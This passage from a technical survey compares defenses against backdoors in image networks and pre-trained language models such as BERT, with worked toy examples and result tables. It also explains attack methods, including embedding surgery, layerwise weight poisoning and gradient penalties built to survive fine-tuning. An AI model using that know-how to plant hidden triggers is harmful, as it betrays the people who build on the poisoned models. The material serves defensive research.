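| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.3 | 71.2 | 71.8 | 82.2 |
| Super-fine-tuning | 46.4 | 73.2 | 88.7 | 95.2 |
| FT-SAM | 17.7 | 54.8 | 72.7 | 91.9 |
| Feature shift tuning | 1.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| D3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

FT-SAM performs badly because it gets a large gradient by disturbing the weights until the clean loss rises, and the attacker has already trained the network to keep its loss low under such disturbances. The 2024 version of the paper adds WaNet, which shows a milder version of the same pattern. At the largest size, the ASR was 21.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, 18.9% after FT-SAM and 1.5% after D3.

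Super-fine-tuning does worse than ordinary fine-tuning in every column, but the hardened backdoor may not be the only reason. The paper uses 5% of the clean data by default, and Sha and colleagues had already found that super-fine-tuning failed against an ordinary Blended backdoor with 10% of the clean data and a peak learning rate of 0.1. If the comparison kept that peak, super-fine-tuning would have done poorly even without the hardening. A fair test would raise the peak to 0.3, as they recommend when data is scarce.

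D3 and feature shift tuning, which both push the head away from its old weights, keep most of their effect. Their push does not depend on the slope of the clean loss, so a flat region does not weaken it in the same way. This is the best evidence so far for making distance an explicit goal instead of relying on a high learning rate to produce it. However, it covers only one kind of preparation by the attacker, and an attacker who knew about D3 might look for a backdoor that survives a rotation of the head.

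Nearly all the results for these methods come from checkpoints with a 10% poisoning rate, but real attackers have no reason to poison that much data if fewer examples will do. D3 is a partial exception, because *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* reports tests against three attacks at rates from 1% to 50%. The ASR never exceeded 2.1%, and at the 1% rate it was 0.7% for BadNets, 0.2% for Blended and 1.3% for the low-frequency attack.

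## Re-initializing the top layers and shifting the features

Min and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 at rates above and below the usual 10% and found that whether ordinary fine-tuning works depends on the rate. They tuned the backdoored networks on clean images, either training all the layers or retraining only the head. Retraining only the head is very restrained, since the head of ResNet-18, a common network for this dataset, contains about 5,000 of the 11 million weights. It still brought the ASR below 5% at poisoning rates of 10% or more, but both methods failed at rates of 5% or less.

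The result is surprising because fewer poisoned examples should produce a weaker backdoor, which should be easier to remove. In the two-weight model, the trigger weight $b$ grows roughly in proportion to the poisoning rate.

### Separate and entangled features

Min and colleagues explain this by how the poisoning rate changes the features. When many training images carry the trigger, their features lie well apart from those of clean images, and a retrained head can separate the two groups. When few images carry it, the features of triggered and clean images overlap, which they call entanglement. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, about 5,000 triggered images share the target class with 5,000 genuine ones. With 0.5% poisoned, the class has only about 250 triggered images, under 5% of its total. So few images contribute little to the loss, which may be why training never builds separate features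 for them.

A small extension of the two-weight model shows why entanglement matters. Let the feature extractor produce two features and let the score be

$$z = w^{\top}(x\,c + t\,g), \qquad w_0 = (3,\,4), \quad c = (0.4,\,0.2), \quad g = (0.6,\,0.8).$$

The vector $c$ is the direction in which the two classes differ, $g$ is what the trigger adds to the features, and $w_0$ is the head of the poisoned checkpoint. The old weights are now the inner products of the head with these two vectors, $a = w_0^{\top}c = 2$ and $b = w_0^{\top}g = 5$, so the model behaves exactly as before. The directions $c$ and $g$ are only 27° apart, so the features are entangled.

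Suppose a defender throws away the head and trains a new one on clean data with the features frozen. Every gradient step is a multiple of $c$, so a head that starts near zero ends up pointing along $c$. A triggered input of class $-1$ then gets a score proportional to

$$-c^{\top}c + c^{\top}g = -0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2,$$

which is positive, so the backdoor still fires. The defender has removed every weight that the attacker put in the head, and clean training has built the backdoor again. If $c$ and $g$ were at right angles, $c^{\top}g$ would be zero and the new head would ignore the trigger.

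This explains the failures at low poisoning rates better than the successes at high ones. A head that starts from its old weights also moves only along $c$, so if $c$ and $g$ are at right angles, it would keep its full response to the trigger. Retraining a real head must benefit from something the model leaves out, such as clean images whose features vary in many directions.

Min and colleagues supported their explanation with two-dimensional plots of the features, in which the clean and triggered groups separate at high poisoning rates and mix at low ones. Such plots can distort distances, and they cannot show that entanglement causes the failure. A comparison of four ways of tuning the same networks is better evidence, because methods that force the features to change should do better if the old features are the problem. The table gives the average ASR at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

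| Head at the start | Trained during tuning | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | Head only | 90.9 |
| Existing | Head and feature extractor | 74.4 |
| New, random | Head and feature extractor | 52.6 |
| New, random | Feature extractor only | 15.1 |

Training the feature extractor as well as the head lowers the ASR by 16.5 points, and re-initializing the head lowers it by another 21.8. The largest improvement, 37.5 points, comes from freezing the new head. A trainable head can adapt to the old features, as in the example above, where the new head ends up within 27° of the old one. When the random head is frozen, the features have to change to fit it.

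The best variant trains slightly fewer weights than the two in the middle of the table, so the ranking does not follow the number of trained weights. It counts as aggressive only because its random head makes the old features useless. Its clean accuracy is lower because the whole extractor has to learn to fit ten arbitrary directions from a small set of clean images.

### Feature shift tuning

Feature shift tuning keeps the pressure on the features but lets the head learn. It solves

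$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ L_{cl}(\theta, w) + \alpha\, w^{\top}w_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert w\rVert = \lVert w_0\rVert,$$

where $L_{cl}$ is the loss on clean data, $w_0$ is the checkpoint's head with all its weights written as one long vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The inner product $w^{\top}w_0$ is large when the new head points the same way as the old one, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions. As in D3, fixing the norm stops the optimizer from simply making the head longer.

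The procedure is short:

1. Keep the checkpoint's feature extractor, store its head as $w_0$ and replace the head with random weights.
2. On each batch of clean images, compute the clean loss plus the penalty and take a gradient step on both the head and the extractor.
3. Rescale the head to the norm of $w_0$, and repeat for about ten epochs.

The method changes the head and the features aggressively, but it trains for only ten epochs, or about 80 steps, which is a tenth of the length of the baseline runs.

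With the norm fixed at $R$, lowering the inner product also increases the distance from the old head, so the penalty has nearly the same effect as the distance term in D3. The two methods differ in where they start. When the head is at an angle $\varphi$ to $w_0$, the part of the penalty's gradient that can turn it has size $\alpha R \sin\varphi$. This is zero at $\varphi = 0$, so the penalty could not move the old head unless the clean loss first turned it slightly. Starting from a random head avoids this problem because, in a space of about 5,000 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle, where the penalty turns the head most strongly. D3 can start from the old head because the gradient of its distance term does not shrink near the starting point.

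In the two-feature example, we use $(4, -3)$ as the random head, which has the same norm as $(3, 4)$ and is at right angles to it. We take one step with a learning rate of 0.1 and $\alpha = 0.2$, treating the clean features as numbers that the step can change directly. The clean loss contributes $(-0.11,\ -0.05)$ to the head's gradient, and the penalty contributes $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. The trigger's features stay the same because no clean image contains the trigger.

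| | Checkpoint | New head, before tuning | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head $w$ | (3, 4) | (4, −3) | (3.95, −3.07) |
| Class direction $c$ | (0.40, 0.20) | (0.40, 0.20) | (0.51, 0.12) |
| Score of a clean input of class +1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Contribution of the trigger | 5.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Score of a triggered input of class −1 | 3.0 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| Angle between $c$ and $g$ | 27° | 27° | 40° |

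The step turns the head further from its old direction and turns the clean features towards the new head. This moves the clean features away from the trigger's, so the two sets of features become less entangled. The example favors the method because $g$ points in exactly the same direction as the old head $w_0$, so any push away from $w_0$ is also a push away from the trigger. In a real checkpoint, the two directions only partly align.

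On CIFAR-10, feature shift tuning left an average ASR of 0.52%. The penalty accounts for much of this reduction. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, tuning with a new head but no penalty left the ASR near 100% in some cases.

On a Swin transformer, a more recent kind of image network, a new head was enough without the penalty. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) offers a possible reason. Attackers usually plant backdoors in transformers by fine-tuning a clean pre-trained model on poisoned data, so the network learns its ordinary features before it is trained on the trigger. This keeps its knowledge of the task separate from its knowledge of the backdoor from the start. A convolutional network trained from scratch on poisoned data learns both at once. In the same experiments, a 1% poisoning rate failed to plant a backdoor in the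 two smaller vision transformers, and the researchers had to raise it to 10%. Transformers may therefore be easier to clean partly because planting the backdoor took more poisoned data.

Min and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, one designed with the defense in mind. It increases entanglement by poisoning very few images and adding others that carry the trigger but keep their true labels, so that the trigger alone no longer marks a separate group. Feature shift tuning still removed the backdoor. This is a reasonable test of the entanglement account, because the attack worsens the proposed cause of the problem. The attack does not target the other step in the argument, that new features for clean images will not respond to the trigger.

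### A rotation that keeps the backdoor

Nothing in the objective guarantees that step. Let $Q$ be any rotation, and suppose that tuning replaced the head $w_0$ with $Qw_0$ and every feature vector $\phi$ with $Q\phi$. Then

$$(Qw_0)^{\top}(Q\phi) = w_0^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,\phi = w_0^{\top}\phi,$$

so every score would stay the same, for clean and triggered inputs alike. In the two-feature example, reversing all the signs gives the head $(-3, -4)$, the class direction $(-0.4, -0.2)$ and the trigger direction $(-0.6, -0.8)$. The inner product with the old head is $-25$, the lowest value possible, and the clean loss is as low as before. The backdoor works perfectly.

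The final features of ResNet-18 cannot be negative, so fine-tuning could not reverse their signs. It could still reorder the features and the head's weights to match, which also leaves every score unchanged and makes the head look very different from the old one. Neither term of the objective involves a triggered image, so the objective does not distinguish such a solution from one without a backdoor.

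The method works when fine-tuning shifts the features of clean images but not those of the trigger. That is plausible when the trigger is a patch of pixels that activates its own small group of neurons, but it depends on the attack. An attacker would want a trigger that relies on the same features the network needs for the target class, so that the trigger's features shift along with those of clean images.

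AdvDoor comes close to this, because its trigger is an adversarial pattern computed to push even a clean network towards the target class. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested AdvDoor and the Input-aware attack on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. The table gives the ASR in percent, with clean accuracy in parentheses.

| Defense | Input-aware | AdvDoor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.16 (90.8) | 68.68 (91.3) |
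| FT-SAM | 2.87 (92.2) | 1.23 (92.2) |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.00 (91.3) | 99.99 (91.1) |

Against AdvDoor, feature shift tuning does worse than ordinary fine-tuning and about as badly as no defense. The rotation argument explains this well, because any features that recognize the target class, including new ones, are likely to respond to a trigger computed to resemble that class. The rotation argument does not explain why FT-SAM succeeds. FT-SAM may succeed because sharpness-aware training makes the network less sensitive to small adversarial patterns in general.

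The ASR of exactly zero for Input-aware is also odd. A network with 91.3% clean accuracy misclassifies about 9% of images, and if the errors were spread evenly, about 1% of the images from other classes would be assigned to the target class. A rate below that suggests that the trigger now pushes images away from the target. The two-feature example shows how such a trigger can still disrupt the model when the ASR is zero. If the head moves all the way to $(-3, -4)$ and the clean features follow while $g$ stays where it was, the trigger contributes $-5$. The attacker can no longer force class $+1$, but the model misclassifies an input from class $+1$ when the trigger is present, because its score is $2 - 5 = -3$.

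*Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) presents a newer attack that survives the method across several datasets. The paper tests this attack and older ones against three of Min and colleagues' variants, using clean data equal to 2% of the poisoned training set. Feature shift tuning was the strongest variant and reduced every older attack to a single-digit ASR. The new attack kept an ASR between 31% and 100%, depending on the dataset and poisoning rate. It also kept a near-perfect ASR under pruning until almost all of the 512 filters in the pruned layer were gone, by which point clean accuracy had collapsed too. A backdoor spread over that many filters has few neurons of its own from which the clean features could be shifted away. However, the paper describes feature shift tuning as using a sharpness-aware objective, which is not in Min and colleagues' formula, so the tested version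 may differ from the original.

### When every user already trains a new head

People who download a pre-trained language model normally add a new random head for their own task, so they already do the re-initialization that helps on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) designed an attack for this situation, called NeuBA, in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*. The attacker continues pre-training a model with an added loss that makes each trigger produce a fixed output vector, whatever the rest of the input contains. For text, the researchers used six rare symbols, such as ≈ and ⊗, and gave them output vectors far apart from one another.

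The attacker does not know the user's task or its classes, but after fine-tuning the new head has to assign each of the six vectors to some class, and every input with the corresponding trigger is classified the same way. If each vector were equally likely to fall into either of two classes, the chance of all six falling into the same one would be $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or about 3%. The attacker could therefore reach both classes in nearly every two-class model by choosing the right trigger. With ten equally likely classes, six triggers would reach between four and five of them on average.

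The attack worked on the language models BERT and RoBERTa and on the image networks VGGNet and ViT, with an ASR of at least 91.9% for every target class in the main experiments. These figures are the best of five fine-tuning runs, so a typical run could be weaker.

Zhang and colleagues then re-initialized more than the head. BERT has a small layer, the pooler, between its 12 transformer layers and the classifier. The researchers tried re-initializing the pooler, the last transformer layer, or both, and re-initializing only the pooler worked best. On VGGNet, they re-initialized the last layer. The table compares the ASR, in percent, after re-initialization and after Fine-Pruning for each of the two target classes.

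| Model and task | No defense | New upper layer | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 100.0 / 93.0 | 58.0 / 7.2 | 8.7 / 12.5 |
| BERT, toxic comments | 99.9 / 91.9 | 26.6 / 75.9 | 9.3 / 44.6 |
| BERT, spam | 99.2 / 92.5 | 26.7 / 1.9 | 2.1 / 2.0 |
| VGGNet, waste sorting | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 82.1 / 11.0 |
| VGGNet, cats and dogs | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 8.5 / 24.2 |
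| VGGNet, traffic signs | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 97.8 | 0.6 / 42.0 |

Replacing the pooler removes part of the backdoor from BERT with almost no loss of accuracy, but replacing the layer in VGGNet has practically no effect. Replacing more of the upper layers did not remove the backdoor either, and accuracy fell as more layers were replaced. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this backdoor is mainly near the top in BERT but not in VGGNet. Fine-Pruning does better because it can act on neurons at any depth, although it lowered accuracy on cats and dogs from 96.1% to 91.0%.

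Re-initialization therefore relies on the backdoor being in the replaced layers. It erases everything the attacker stored there but does not directly change the layers below. If those lower layers still turn the trigger into a strong, constant signal, the new layers may learn to respond to it, as the new head did in the two-feature example.

### Backdoors in the lower layers and the word embeddings

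The lowest part of a language model is its embedding table, which has one vector for each word or word fragment. During fine-tuning, a word's vector receives a gradient only when that word occurs in the batch. If the trigger is a rare word that never occurs in the tuning data, the gradient on its vector is exactly zero, as it is for $b$ in the two-weight model.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, built this into an attack on BERT. They used five rare word fragments, such as "cf" and "mn", as triggers. In a step they call embedding surgery, they picked ten words strongly associated with each task's target class, averaged those words' vectors and gave the average to the triggers. In a film-review model, "cf" would then start with a meaning close to "great" and "amazing".

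After the surgery they train the model on poisoned data with a loss that also resists later fine-tuning. In the notation used for the effect of one clean step, it is

$$L_{bd}(\theta) + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\ -G_{bd}^{\top}G_{cl}\bigr).$$

The second term penalizes opposing gradients, so the attacker looks for weights from which the user's first fine-tuning steps will leave the backdoor intact or even strengthen it. The attacker can estimate $G_{cl}$ well enough from a similar public dataset, without the user's data.

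The first-order formula holds only for small steps, so a larger learning rate should weaken the attack more. Kurita and colleagues compared their default learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and batch size of 32 with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and batch size of 8. The attacker knew the fine-tuning data in these runs. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Attack | Film reviews, default | Film reviews, higher rate | Toxic comments, default | Toxic comments, higher rate |
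|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 100 | 39.5 | 99.2 | 56.7 |
| With gradient penalty | 100 | 50.5 | 100 | 64.2 |
| With penalty and embedding surgery | 100 | 63.1 | 100 | 100 |

On film reviews, most of the drop in attack success rate (ASR) comes from the learning rate. Raising only the learning rate reduced the ASR of the full attack to 65.0%, while changing only the batch size left it at 99.7%. Poisoning the model at the higher rate as well did not help the attacker, so the drop does not come from a mismatch between the poisoning and fine-tuning rates. The higher rate also lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor by about two points. On toxic comments, it did not weaken the full attack.

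An unchanged trigger embedding is not enough to preserve a backdoor, because the layers above it must also keep responding to it. On film reviews at the higher rate, the full attack had an ASR of 63.1%, compared with 38.6% for embedding surgery without poisoned training and 34.9% for surgery applied after poisoned training. Fine-tuning can therefore break a backdoor by changing the layers that do receive gradients, even if the trigger's embedding stays the same.

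That leaves an attacker with a reason to protect the layers in between. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, fine-tuning changes BERT's upper layers much more than its lower ones. Ordinary poisoning computes its loss from the output of the last layer and so changes mostly the upper layers, the same ones that the user will later overwrite. The layerwise attack instead attaches one shared classifier to the output of every layer and adds up the losses:

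$$L = \sum_i \Bigl[\ell\bigl(F(\hat h_i),\, y_{target}\bigr) + \ell\bigl(F(h_i),\, y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\hat h_i$ and $h_i$ are the outputs of layer $i$ for a text with and without the trigger, $F$ is the shared classifier and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. Even the first layers must then produce an output that $F$ assigns to the attacker's class whenever the trigger is present.

After fine-tuning at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, five times the attacker's, the layerwise backdoor still had an ASR of 56.5% on short film reviews, compared with 12.0% for ordinary poisoning and 18.0% for Kurita and colleagues' penalty without the embedding surgery. A clean model misclassifies 8.9% of these texts in the same way. The layerwise backdoor's advantage was smaller on long reviews, where one trigger among about 230 words has less influence, and disappeared in one of the spam tests.

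In the same experiment, the researchers located the surviving backdoor by making predictions from each layer's output after fine-tuning. The early layers still responded strongly to the trigger, and the effect faded only in the top few. Re-initializing those top layers would mostly discard the part of the backdoor that fine-tuning was already weakening. The researchers did not test this. Re-initializing would still probably weaken the backdoor somewhat, because new upper layers might respond less to the trigger than old ones trained to respond to it.

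Later work on transformers gives mixed evidence about how deep ordinary backdoors lie. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) studied BERT on film reviews with two attacks, one that inserts a word and one that uses a particular sentence structure. In the word embeddings and other low layers, it zeroed the parameters that poisoned training had changed more than the layer's average. Only the changes in the word embeddings were strongly related to the backdoor. This suggests that part of the backdoor ends up at the very bottom of the model even when the attacker does not try to put it there.

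*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) studied a large language model with a backdoor that steers the sentiment of its answers, and found most of the backdoor's signal in the middle and late layers. Its method identifies a direction in the model's internal activations that marks the backdoor and edits the weights to remove it. Editing the middle and late layers removed most of the backdoor and reduced the model's measured capability by 0.21%. Editing the early layers too removed it completely, but the capability loss rose to between 3.45% and 4.05%, probably because all later layers depend on the early ones.

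An attacker can also put the whole trigger in the embedding layer, as the EmbedX attack does. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested EmbedX on nine combinations of model and task, and two existing cleaning methods failed to remove it reliably. One changes only the small matrices that low-rank fine-tuning adds, and the other prunes only the linear layers, so neither changes the vectors that hold the trigger. Feature shift tuning and a new pooler would have the same limitation, although both might disrupt the layers that use those vectors.

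### Shrinking the weights while pre-training continues

A defender who does not know where the backdoor is can put pressure on many layers at once. Zhu, Cui and colleagues, in *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training* (2023), do this before the model reaches any user. They have in mind a platform that hosts models and wants to clean them without knowing what people will use them for. Their method, RECIPE, continues the original pre-training on a small amount of plain text with a penalty on the size of the weights:

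$$L = \sum_{i\in A} \lVert W_i\rVert + L_{PT}.$$

Here $W_i$ is the weight matrix of layer $i$, $A$ is the chosen set of layers, and $L_{PT}$ is the pre-training loss. For BERT, this is the loss for guessing words hidden from a sentence. The penalty shrinks all the chosen weights, and the pre-training loss restores the ones that ordinary text requires but not those that serve only the trigger.

The penalty is stronger than ordinary weight decay. Unlike weight decay, it does not weaken as the weights shrink, because the gradient of the norm $\lVert W\rVert$ has length one however small the matrix becomes.

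Adding such a penalty to the two-weight model gives

$$L = \log(1+e^{-a}) + 0.1\sqrt{a^2+b^2}.$$

With the penalty, numerical integration from $a = 2$ and $b = 5$ shows $b$ falling below $a$ when the product of learning rate and steps is about 30. With clean tuning alone, $a$ exceeded $b$ only when the product reached 144, and $b$ never decreased. Under the penalty, $b$ continues to zero and $a$ settles at about 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence on clean inputs. A penalty weight of 0.5 or more would be too strong because the clean loss could not keep $a$ above zero.

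The real experiments follow the same pattern. Zhu, Cui and colleagues took a BERT model backdoored with BadPre, an attack that corrupts pre-training whenever a trigger word is present. They removed each term of the loss in turn, then fine-tuned each version on film reviews. The reported ASR is the highest across the attack's five triggers.

| Treatment before fine-tuning | Clean accuracy (%) | Highest ASR (%) |
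|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 99.3 |
| Continued pre-training only | 91.8 | 95.5 |
| Weight penalty only | 82.6 | 19.9 |
| Both | 90.1 | 12.7 |

More training on clean text leaves the backdoor almost intact, just as clean steps leave $b$ unchanged. The penalty alone destroys both the backdoor and much of the model's ability. An ASR of 12.7% is close to what ordinary mistakes would produce in a two-class model that misclassifies 10% of clean reviews. With the penalty at a tenth of its default strength, the ASR stayed at 96.8%, and at one and a half times the default, accuracy fell to 84.9%.

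RECIPE also worked against NeuBA and POR, a similar attack with word triggers. On film reviews, it reduced the highest ASR from 100% to between 12% and 15% in both BERT and RoBERTa. Pruning only the last layer left the highest ASR at 100% for both attacks, which again indicates that the backdoor extends below the top layer. The cleaning used 20,000 passages from a collection of books, but 500 were enough for BadPre. With only five, the ASR was 22.6% and accuracy fell to 86.2%. On models without a backdoor, RECIPE lowered accuracy on film reviews by 0.1 points for BERT and 1.7 for RoBERTa, a modest loss for a platform that cannot tell which of its models are poisoned.

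An attacker who expects the penalty can apply it during the poisoning to find a backdoor that needs only small weights. Zhu, Cui and colleagues tried this with POR, and RECIPE still reduced the highest ASR on film reviews from 100% to 16.9%. They also counted the neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. In the ordinary POR model, cleaning reduced the number of these neurons on film reviews from 1,455 to 749, so about half still responded to the trigger even though the trigger no longer changed the model's answer.

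## Underfitting a poisoned dataset so that the backdoor is not learned

The methods described so far use clean data to repair a poisoned checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues studied the reverse case, where the checkpoint is clean and the tuning data is poisoned. The victim controls the training but does not know which examples are poisoned, or whether any are. The victim wants the model to learn the task without learning the trigger.

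This is possible if the model learns the task before the backdoor. To check the order, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on a poisoned version of SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, and measured clean accuracy and ASR throughout. Accuracy rose early and ASR rose later. They call the first period the moderate-fitting stage, when the model has mainly learned what most of the examples have in common, and the second the overfitting stage, when it has also learned the trigger. Plots of the features fit this account. Early in training, triggered negative reviews lay among the ordinary negative ones. By the end, they had formed four separate clusters, one for each of the trigger words "cf", "mn", "bb" and "tq".

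### Limiting epochs, learning rate and capacity

Zhu and colleagues tried three ways of keeping the model in the first stage: cutting the number of epochs from ten to two or one, lowering the learning rate from $2\times10^{-5}$ to as little as $5\times10^{-7}$, and reducing the model's capacity, meaning how much it can change during tuning.

For the third restraint they started from methods that freeze the pre-trained weights and train a small number of new ones. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a trained product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. Adapters are small extra layers, and prefix tuning adds trained vectors that each layer reads alongside the text. Ordinary LoRA and ordinary adapters did not protect well against the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues blamed the fact that each layer has its own separate set of new weights, which together still allow too much change. They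 therefore generated all the new weights, in every layer, from a single source:

$$V = \mathrm{Proj}_2(\sigma(\mathrm{Proj}_1(E))).$$

Here $V$ is a list of all the new weights and $E$ is a trained vector. $\mathrm{Proj}_1$ reduces $E$ to a few numbers (the bottleneck), $\sigma$ is an activation function, and $\mathrm{Proj}_2$ expands the result to the length of $V$. Fine-tuning updates $E$ and both projections.

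With adapters on SST-2 and word triggers, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 cut the ASR from 97.15% to 8.11%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%. A model with that accuracy misclassifies about 6% of clean reviews, so an ASR of 8.11% means it learned almost none of the backdoor.

Capacity is a doubtful explanation for this result, because $\mathrm{Proj}_2$ is itself trainable. Ignoring constant terms, the new weights are $V = Ph$, where $h$ holds the bottleneck's values and $P$ is the matrix of $\mathrm{Proj}_2$. With a bottleneck of 1, $h$ is a single number and $P$ is a column as long as $V$, so training can reach any desired weights $V^*$ by learning $P = V^*/h$. Even the narrowest bottleneck therefore allows every setting of the new weights, and it would restrict them only if $\mathrm{Proj}_2$ were frozen.

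The bottleneck does affect how fast $V$ moves. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $V$, and treat $h$ as directly trainable for simplicity. One step changes $P$ by $-\eta\, g h^{\top}$ and $h$ by $-\eta P^{\top} g$, so to first order

$$\Delta V \approx -\eta\left(\lVert h\rVert^2 g + PP^{\top} g\right).$$

The first term contains $\lVert h\rVert^2$, a sum over the numbers in the bottleneck. If those numbers have a similar size at every width, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 4 makes this term about eight times smaller. The second term moves $V$ only along the columns of $P$, which are at most 32 directions in a very high-dimensional space. The result is much the same with Adam, a common optimizer that takes steps of similar size for every weight. The changes in $P$ then move each entry of $V$ in proportion to $\sum_j |h_j|$, which also shrinks about eightfold.

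This is an inference from the formula that Zhu and colleagues do not make. If it is right, a narrow bottleneck works like a low learning rate. In the two-weight model, slowing a run eightfold would lower the product from 1,000, where the backdoor fires, to 125, where it does not. The learning curves from Zhu and colleagues are consistent with this. With a bottleneck of 256, accuracy and ASR both became high. With a bottleneck of 1, accuracy fluctuated for a while before rising, and ASR stayed low until the end of training. Raising the learning rate eightfold at a bottleneck of 4 would test the inference directly. If the backdoor came back, the protection would have come from slow training, and a user who trained for longer would lose that protection.

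### Triggers that change the whole input

Triggers made of a few odd words are the easiest to leave unlearned. Zhu and colleagues also tested an attack that inserts a fixed sentence and one that rewrites the text in the style of the Bible. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR on SST-2 in percent. The runs that vary the bottleneck use LoRA, and the others fine-tune the whole model.

| Restraint | Sentence: accuracy | Sentence: ASR | Style: accuracy | Style: ASR |
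|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck of 32 | 94.6 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 86.0 |
| Bottleneck of 1 | 92.8 | 42.2 | 91.4 | 60.9 |
| 10 epochs | 94.9 | 99.9 | 94.2 | 86.2 |
| 2 epochs | 93.0 | 87.0 | 94.0 | 72.2 |
| 1 epoch | 90.8 | 35.2 | 93.8 | 61.8 |
| Learning rate $2\times10^{-5}$ | 94.8 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 86.2 |
| Learning rate $1\times10^{-6}$ | 93.0 | 94.1 | 93.3 | 61.2 |
| Learning rate $5\times10^{-7}$ | 91.6 | 60.8 | 91.8 | 42.2 |

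Every restraint weakens both backdoors, but none removes them. With the inserted sentence, the model learns the task and the backdoor at nearly the same time, so no stopping point gives both a fully trained classifier and a harmless trigger. After two epochs, the model is still about two points short of its final accuracy, and the trigger already works 87% of the time.

Some of the style attack's remaining successes may be ordinary classification errors, since a review rewritten in biblical language can lose much of its sentiment. The ASR of a model trained on clean data would show how many.

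The sentence-trigger runs also test whether only the product of learning rate and training length matters. The runs that vary the number of epochs used a rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, so one epoch gives the same product as ten epochs at $5\times10^{-7}$. Accuracy was similar, at 90.8% and 91.6%, but the ASR was 35.2% in the short run and 60.8% in the long one. Two epochs at $5\times10^{-6}$ and ten at $10^{-6}$ also have equal products, and both gave an accuracy of 93.0%, with an ASR of 87.0% and 94.1% respectively. The product predicts how well the model learns the task, but in both pairs the model learned less of the trigger in the shorter run at the higher rate. This is weak evidence for cutting epochs rather than the learning rate, since it comes from only two pairs of runs.

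A third attack rewrites each text to have a particular grammatical structure. With a bottleneck of 1, its ASR was still 42.1% when 10% of the data was poisoned and 65.9% when 20% was. The poisoning rate mattered much less for word triggers, whose ASR rose only from 10.2% to 14.5% as the rate went from 2.5% to 12.5%. On AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic, training for fewer epochs or at a lower learning rate did little against the grammatical trigger. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changes news text so heavily that the model learns to recognize the trigger almost at once.

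Moderate fitting gave a lower ASR than four existing defenses against all four text attacks. ONION, which deletes words that look out of place, was close on word triggers, with 10.2% against 7.9%, but left the sentence trigger at 99.9%. The comparison is somewhat biased toward moderate fitting because its figure for the sentence attack comes from the narrow bottleneck and its figure for the style attack from the low learning rate. A victim who does not know the attack could not choose between them this way.

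Restraint has a drawback that average accuracy can hide. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news items and trained one model on both tasks, without any poisoned data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Setting | Film reviews | News items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 95.0 | 92.8 |
| 1 epoch | 93.7 | 83.9 |
| Learning rate $5\times10^{-6}$ | 94.2 | 93.1 |
| Learning rate $5\times10^{-7}$ | 91.9 | 69.1 |

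They ran this test to show that the two stages occur whenever a dataset contains a common pattern and a rare one. The test also shows that restrained training does not distinguish a trigger from any other rare pattern. A user whose data includes a small but important category, such as reports of a rare side effect, would lose accuracy mostly on that category.

For images, they fine-tuned a VGG16 pre-trained on ImageNet on a poisoned version of CIFAR-10. Five epochs at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$ sharply reduced the ASR of a patch trigger but also lowered accuracy somewhat. The same settings did not prevent the backdoor when the trigger was blended into the whole picture. In both text and images, then, restrained fine-tuning works best when the trigger changes a small part of the input.

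### Whether the model learns the task or the trigger first

Moderate fitting requires the model to learn the task before the trigger, but Li and colleagues' image networks learned the trigger first. Zhu and colleagues explain this conflict by differences in pre-training and learning rate. Li and colleagues started at a learning rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, 200 times the rate in the successful VGG16 run.

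Li and colleagues made early learning of the trigger the basis of a defense, Anti-Backdoor Learning. It trains on the poisoned dataset in four steps:

1. For 20 epochs, minimize $\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell$ instead of the usual loss $\ell$, with $\gamma = 0.5$. Once the loss is below 0.5, training pushes it back up. Clean examples stay near the threshold, while poisoned ones, which the network learns faster, still fall below it.
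2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as suspects.
3. Train normally on the full dataset for 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, minimize the loss on the other examples and maximize it on the suspects, at a learning rate of 0.0001.

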